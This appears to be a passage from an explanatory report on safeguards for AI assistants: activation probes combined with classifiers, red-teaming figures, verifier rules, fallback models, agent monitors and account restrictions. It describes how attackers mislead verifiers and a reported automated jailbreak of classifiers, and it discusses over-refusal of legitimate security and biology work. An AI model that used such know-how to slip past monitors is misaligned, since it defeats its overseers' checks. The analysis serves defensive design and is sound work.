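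A cascade of two exchange classifiers then reduced the computation needed. The first stage still used about 77% of the system's computation because it had to read all traffic. The final design replaces this stage with an activation probe, which computes a logit as a weighted sum of the assistant's internal activations, using learned weights. The assistant has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier.

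Training the probe was harder than running it, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may begin with the same harmless sentences as an innocent one. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this:

- They averaged the logits over 16 tokens, so that a single misleading word could not trigger a flag.
- They gave the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe could then score a harmless opening as harmless without a large penalty, while a confident false alarm was heavily penalised.

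If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, which happened in about 5.5% of live traffic, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit.

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a 90% probability of harm and the external classifier gives it 20%. The logits are 2.20 and −1.39, and the final logit is 0.58, or 64%. If the external classifier gives it 0.1% instead, the final probability drops to 13%. A simple average of the probabilities would be 45%, because averaging logits gives more weight to probabilities very close to 0% or 100%.

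Although the weights add up to 1, this rule is closer to combining evidence than it looks. The system refuses when the final logit passes a threshold, so doubling both weights and the threshold would produce the same refusals. Only the ratio of the weights affects the decision, and here the probe and the classifier count almost equally. The final number should not be read as a probability of harm unless it is calibrated on live traffic.

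### Why the probe and the classifier complement each other

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether a probe, which reads activations, judges attempted jailbreaks differently from an external classifier, which reads text. They ranked the attempts by each classifier's score and found a lower *rank correlation* between the probe and the external classifier than between two external classifiers of different sizes. The probe and the classifiers had learned from similar data, so the difference probably comes from what they read.

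Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining the Haiku classifier with the smaller external one, even though the probe added almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test set, which could make the combinations look better than they are. Equal weights did almost as well, so the effect is probably small.

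The rankings came from about 7,000 exchanges in which testers tried to get harmful information. They are good evidence that the two classifiers miss different attacks, but little evidence about whether both flag the same harmless traffic, which would reduce the cascade's precision. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so the second stage has false alarms to correct there.

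Anthropic suggests that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can influence the assistant's output more easily than its internal activations. This may not hold for every probe. One that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested separated ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones very well (AUROC 0.93), but blocked none of the requests that an attack had tailored to evade it. That probe read one layer of a much older model, whereas Anthropic's reads every layer and performed worse when it read fewer.

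### Cost, refusals and red-teaming

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems in work they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They report computation relative to the previous generation, and define a *high-risk vulnerability* as a jailbreak that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

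| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two external classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about one eighth as much computation as the earlier cascade and one fortieth as much as the single-exchange classifier.

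The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's public summary reports an 87% drop from the original Constitutional Classifiers' refusal rate of 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% in the table, which comes from a newer implementation of the same two-classifier design. The final system also refuses more traffic than either the single exchange classifier or the earlier cascade. Its 0.05% refusal rate in the shadow deployment includes any harmful exchanges it flagged correctly, so the share of harmless exchanges wrongly refused can hardly be higher. That rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

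The evidence of greater robustness comes from *red-teaming*, in which Anthropic paid people to look for jailbreaks. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail.

One vulnerability is too few to rank the systems with much confidence. If the final system were as vulnerable as the earlier cascade, testers would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also differed, because Anthropic changed the rewards and half the questions after testing the single exchange classifier, and the four systems protected different Claude models. The results are consistent with a real improvement, but they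 are stronger evidence that the system using less compute was not much weaker.

### What the design leaves out, and later tests

Constitutional Classifiers++ covers only weapons capable of mass harm, and its classifiers judge the exchange rather than the user's intent. Its results are a poor guide to requests like the laptop question, where intent matters more.

The probe also escalates every exchange that scores above its threshold, not just the uncertain ones. The results therefore support including the probe's score in the final decision under a threshold rule, but they do not cover a band rule or show how the weights should change when the first-stage score is near 0.5. The classifiers may have different errors in common on other subjects, so a service would have to estimate its own weights there.

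Red-teaming by paid volunteers can also miss attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), later reported an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The paper does not specify which generation of Anthropic's system was tested, so the result may not apply to the version with the probe. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed defences against the attack. UK AISI expects that improving the classifiers alone may not be enough, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many interactions, which combining two scores for one exchange cannot reveal.

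## What happens when the verifier and the assistant disagree

The two classifiers' combined scores determine whether they flag a request, but the assistant decides separately whether to answer it. It may refuse a request the verifier has cleared, or be willing to answer one the verifier has flagged.

| | Verifier clears | Verifier condemns |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant willing** | User gets an answer | Disagreement |
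| **Assistant unwilling** | Disagreement | User gets a refusal |

Suppose the assistant would refuse the laptop question, but the verifier clears it. If the verifier is *block-only*, the refusal stands, because the verifier can only block answers. If the verifier's verdict is *final*, it overturns the refusal, and the service has to give the user an answer. If the assistant would answer but the verifier rejects the request, the service refuses under either rule.

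A verifier whose verdict is final is harder to build than one that can only block, because a service can throw away an answer, but throwing away a refusal leaves it with nothing to send. The service would have to tell the assistant to try again with permission to answer, or use a version of the assistant trained to refuse less. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra is block-only, since it restricts dual-use help beyond what Astra's own training refuses. OpenAI does loosen refusals for approved accounts, but not because the verifier cleared a particular request.

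### Block-only and final verdicts compared

In an invented example, the assistant answers 5% of harmful requests and refuses 4% of harmless ones. The verifier labels 10% of harmful requests as harmless and 2% of harmless ones as harmful, and the two models' errors are independent.

If the verifier can only block, a request gets an answer only when both models accept it. The service therefore answers 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of harmful requests and refuses 1 − 0.96 × 0.98 = 5.92% of harmless ones. If the verifier's verdict is final, the system has the same error rates as the verifier.

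| Who decides | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | 5% | 4% |
| Assistant with a block-only verifier | 0.5% | 5.92% |
| Verifier with a final verdict | 10% | 2% |

If these rates hold for the 950 harmful and 49,950 harmless requests that the first stage escalated earlier, a system with a block-only verifier answers about 5 harmful requests and refuses 2,957 harmless ones. If the verifier's verdict is final instead, the system answers 95 harmful requests and refuses 999 harmless ones. The block-only rule prevents 90 harmful answers but adds 1,958 wrongful refusals, or about 22 for each harmful answer prevented.

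The 0.5% figure depends heavily on the two models' errors being independent. With an error correlation of 0.4, close to what Yang measured between two language models, both models would miss about 3.1% of harmful requests. If the verifier missed every harmful request the assistant missed, the figure would be 5%, and the verifier would prevent no harmful answers.

The two rules also differ in what an attacker gains by misleading the verifier. The next table shows the share of harmful requests answered, assuming a manipulation always works on the model it targets and does not affect the other.

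| Which model the attacker misleads | Block-only | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5% | 10% |
| The assistant | 10% | 10% |
| The verifier | 5% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

If the verifier's verdict is final, an attacker only has to fool the verifier. If the verifier can only block requests, the assistant can still refuse one that the verifier lets through, so the attacker needs wording that works on both.

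A manipulated verifier can also cause false alarms, and neither rule prevents these. If someone plants alarming text on a web page and a user's assistant reads it, the verifier might flag the user's harmless request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns that text the user did not type can trigger the company's classifiers, which review files, search results and memory as well as the user's message.

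### When blocking is worth the cost

Whether 22 wrongful refusals are too many to prevent one harmful answer depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *R* be the cost of wrongly refusing a harmless request, *H* the cost of answering a harmful one, and *p* the probability that the request is harmful. On average, answering costs *pH* and refusing costs (1 − *p*)*R*. Blocking is cheaper when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*R*, which rearranges to

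*p* > *R* / (*R* + *H*).

If a harmful answer is 20 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the service should refuse when the probability of harm is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. It has to correct that probability for live traffic before applying the threshold.

The threshold should fall as the possible harm becomes more severe:

| Cost of a harmful answer, in wrongful refusals | Block when the probability of harm exceeds |
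|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

At a cost of 1,000, the threshold is about the same as the base rate in the invented example, so the service might refuse a request with nothing suspicious about it. Anthropic came close to this in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Vetted organisations can use a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, called Mythos 5.

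A better classifier can reduce wrongful refusals without a higher threshold, because it scores more harmless requests below the threshold. In August, Anthropic rewrote its classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic still blocks some requests that it considers very likely harmless, as a safety margin. The 85% figure counts correct and mistaken transfers together, so it doesn't show what share of the remaining transfers are mistakes.

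Two similar tasks can also need different thresholds if one attracts more attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the compiled version. Anthropic accepts that this will block some people who search compiled programs for legitimate reasons.

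The cost threshold can be applied to each of the four combinations in the invented example:

| Assistant | Verifier | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | Clears | 5 | 46,993 | 0.01% |
| Willing | Condemns | 43 | 959 | 4.3% |
| Unwilling | Clears | 90 | 1,958 | 4.4% |
| Unwilling | Condemns | 812 | 40 | 95.3% |

At a cost of 20, the threshold for refusing is a 4.8% probability of harm, and both kinds of disagreement fall just below it. The lowest-cost policy is therefore to refuse only when both models object, although the costs of the block-only and final rules are less than 10% higher. At a cost of 100, the threshold is 1%, and the service should refuse when either model objects, as it does with a block-only verifier.

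Treating the verifier's verdict as final is never the best rule in this example, because the assistant's refusal is about as informative as that verdict. The rule would make more sense if the verifier were much more accurate or had better evidence, such as an employer's confirmation of the repair job. If a request is refused only when both models object, an attacker needs to mislead only one of them, and the calculation leaves out this weakness.

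### Responses between answering and refusing

The service does not have to choose between a full answer and a refusal. Suppose a limited answer does 2 units of harm if the request is harmful, compared with 20 for a full answer. If the request is harmless, the limited answer costs the user 0.2 units of lost help, compared with 1 for a refusal. The average costs are:

- 20*p* for a full answer
- 2*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) for a limited answer
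- 1 − *p* for a refusal

A full answer has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 1.1%, a refusal when it is above 28.6%, and a limited answer in between. When the assistant would answer but the verifier flags the request, *p* is 4.3%, and the expected loss is 0.86 units for a full answer, 0.96 for a refusal and 0.28 for a limited answer. Because the losses from a full answer and a refusal are nearly the same, the service gains more from offering a good limited answer than from choosing correctly between the other two.

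A limited answer, like the safe-completions described earlier, is one of several such options. The table applies them to the laptop question.

| Response | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limited answer | The assistant explains only official account recovery | A repair technician may need more |
| Clarifying question | The assistant asks whose laptop it is | A thief can lie |
| Less capable model | An older model answers | An older model probably knows the same methods |
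| Pause for confirmation | An agent stops before resetting the password and asks the user to approve | A thief will approve |
| Human review | A person reads the conversation before the assistant answers | The user has to wait |
| Later action on the account | The assistant answers, and the service looks for a pattern of suspicious requests | A thief may need only one answer |

In the invented example, a service that sent only the disagreements to people would need them to review 3,050 of every million requests. At one minute each, this would take about 51 hours, compared with about 850 hours to review everything the first stage escalated. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the system would answer only 5 harmful requests and refuse only 40 harmless ones. But the assistant has to make a decision on every escalated request before the service can find the disagreements, even on requests the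 verifier has already judged harmful.

### Switching to a less capable model

OpenAI and Anthropic both send some suspicious requests to a weaker model. This works much better for harms that depend on the assistant's ability, such as finding unknown software flaws, than for the laptop question.

OpenAI introduced *rerouting* with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says automated monitors look for suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at such tasks. OpenAI describes the monitors only as classifier-based, so they may not have included a reasoning model like Astra's. The checks initially applied to whole accounts, but OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. A rerouted user could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining a programme for verified security work.

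Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards combine a probe with a language-model classifier, much as Constitutional Classifiers++ does. If the safeguards block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. When it launched Fable 5, it argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better for the user than a refusal.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 limits the harm to what a model already on general release can do. Anthropic found that the classifiers consistently flagged its cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. It concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than the older model. This conclusion holds only for requests the classifiers detect, because Fable 5.1 answers any disguised request they miss with its full ability.

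The choice of fallback depends on the subject and the capability of the original model. Anthropic describes these rules for two other models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5:

| Flagged request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | No fallback, with safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on developing frontier language models | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
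| Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could create serious risk. Opus 5.5 is more capable, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

The user sees a notice of the switch to the weaker model and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, and a flagged request that is still in the conversation may trigger the classifiers again. If the user has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to the weaker model. The weaker model has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

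An older fallback model may be safer because it knows less, but it may behave worse in other ways. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its classifiers and fallbacks in about 720 simulated investigations. Falling back to other models caused minor declines on several measures of good behaviour because the replacement was sometimes less well aligned, though it was also less able to help with anything dangerous. A service that adds a fallback should therefore test the whole system, since the main assistant's results do not cover answers written by another model.

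### Pausing for the user's confirmation

Astra has a second monitor, which checks whether an agent is exceeding its user's instructions. It reads the agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and looks for signs such as moving private data without permission. If it finds a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that users of ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex may then be asked to review the action before it continues, while a task run through the API stops.

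Asking the user to confirm an action works when the verifier flags it as a possible mistake by the assistant, because the user knows what they wanted. If an agent asked to free up disk space is about to delete a folder of photographs, the user can easily say whether that is acceptable. Confirmation is almost worthless when the verifier flags the user as possibly malicious, because a malicious user will approve the action.

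OpenAI runs this monitor alongside the agent instead of making each action wait for approval, and warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some API requests, the system cannot connect separate calls into one conversation, so it can alert the customer but cannot pause the work automatically.

Developers who build their own agents can be stricter and check each action before it runs. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* recommends comparing each proposed tool call with the approved scope of the work. The developer's system should deny unauthorised actions, hold ambiguous or high-risk ones for a person to approve, and block actions if the review system is unavailable.

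### Review before or after the answer

Review before the assistant answers can prevent harm, but honest users have to wait when their requests are held. Review afterwards adds no delay and can use more evidence, including later messages and other conversations, but by then the answer has already been sent.

Reviewing answers after sending them helps more when an attacker needs many answers. Suppose the review detects 30% of harmful answers and the service suspends the account before the next request. An attacker who needs only one answer already has it by then. An attacker who needs ten in a row gets them all only if the review misses the first nine, which has a probability of 0.7⁹, or about 4%, if each detection is independent. The attacker could open new accounts, so the service would also need to link them.

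OpenAI uses similar reasoning for biological and chemical weapons. At the risk level that covers beginners seeking help with known pathogens, it worries less about one answer getting past one safeguard, because it expects a beginner to need repeated, tailored help over several steps. For cyberattacks, it also considers campaigns in which a user combines individually permissible steps across sessions or accounts. A verifier that reads only one request cannot detect one.

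To review requests later, a service must keep records of them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring that all traffic on models of that capability be kept for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It uses the records to find new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests, and false positives. For customers whose agreements prevent it from keeping data, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, presumably because it has less to review afterwards.

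### Changing the rules for an account

An account's history can change the starting odds that its next request is malicious. In the earlier example, 2% of the people who ask the laptop question are thieves. If an account's record multiplies the odds of malice by ten, the probability rises from 2% to 17%. With a threshold of 4.8%, the service would refuse this user but answer the same request from an ordinary user.

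OpenAI can make the assistant itself more cautious. It trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary for cybersecurity, which rules out most of the dual-use help that the standard policy allows. OpenAI applies this boundary to accounts it considers higher-risk, and gives its monitors more context on those users. Astra also has a stricter boundary for biology, with a safety score of 0.977 out of 1. That score measures how safely Astra responds, not how many harmless questions it refuses.

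OpenAI may also monitor a user more closely, tighten blocking, remove access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. It may invite the user to apply for trusted access as well. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

Account-level rules can turn a low error rate into a serious problem for specialists. Suppose a service restricts any account that receives three flags in a day. A security engineer sends 100 harmless requests that reach the verifier, and each has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged. If the errors are independent, the engineer has a 32% chance of losing access that day. Someone who sends only two such requests can't reach three flags.

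Many businesses serve thousands of people through a single OpenAI account. If a business does not give each user a code, called a *safety identifier*, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation because of suspicious traffic. If users have identifiers, OpenAI may restrict only the person concerned, after human review and warnings.

Trusted access loosens the rules, and OpenAI's tests suggest how much legitimate work the standard safeguards prevent. In one test, the model has to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with the settings of Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's cyber access programme. The rate for authorised attacks that test a system's defences rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue still blocks a lot, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate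 set of unrestricted cyber requests with the same settings.

Passing that test does not make the access available. In its overview of Daybreak, OpenAI says Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Daybreak Blue and refuses less only for organisations approved for the higher tier, Daybreak Red. Individuals can generally apply only for Daybreak Blue, which requires identity verification and a physical security key. An independent researcher with a legitimate need may therefore have to use a less capable model.

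### Wrongly blocked users and appeals

We have good evidence that these systems block legitimate work, but much less evidence of how often they do. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, found dozens of reported false positives on the public page where developers discuss Codex. According to Vaughan, repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests until the user joined the trusted access programme or the restriction ended. The reports come from people who noticed and complained, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. OpenAI expected rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic, but that portion would include correctly flagged requests.

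The reported rates also depend on what people ask. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. On Terminal-Bench, a test of coding and other computer tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and switched to Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the system card. Some of those tasks may resemble security work, so the test is not representative of all coding. But professionals who do similar tasks would be switched to Opus 4.8 much more often than the average user.

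Anthropic took real cyber-related conversations that a language model had judged purely defensive, and found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. This is evidence that later safeguards improved on Fable 5's, though the language model may have misjudged some conversations.

Wrong blocks can also cost the user money. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including those flagged for biology, to discourage coordinated attacks. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at that point. Anthropic says the categories it charges for have its lowest false positive rates.

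Users can challenge a decision only if they know about it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to alter a narrow set of requests about developing frontier models and steer the answers without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, reports that Anthropic reversed the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism. The revised card instead describes a fallback to an Opus model.

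Both companies let users report mistakes, Codex users through the `/feedback` command and Claude users through the "Send feedback" option. An API customer who loses access to OpenAI's cyber models can ask support to restore it before the usual seven-day restriction ends. The companies' reporting instructions don't include figures for how many complaints they receive, how quickly they respond or how many decisions they reverse. Those figures would still miss users who gave up without complaining, so a service would also have to review a random sample of blocked requests to estimate its error rate.
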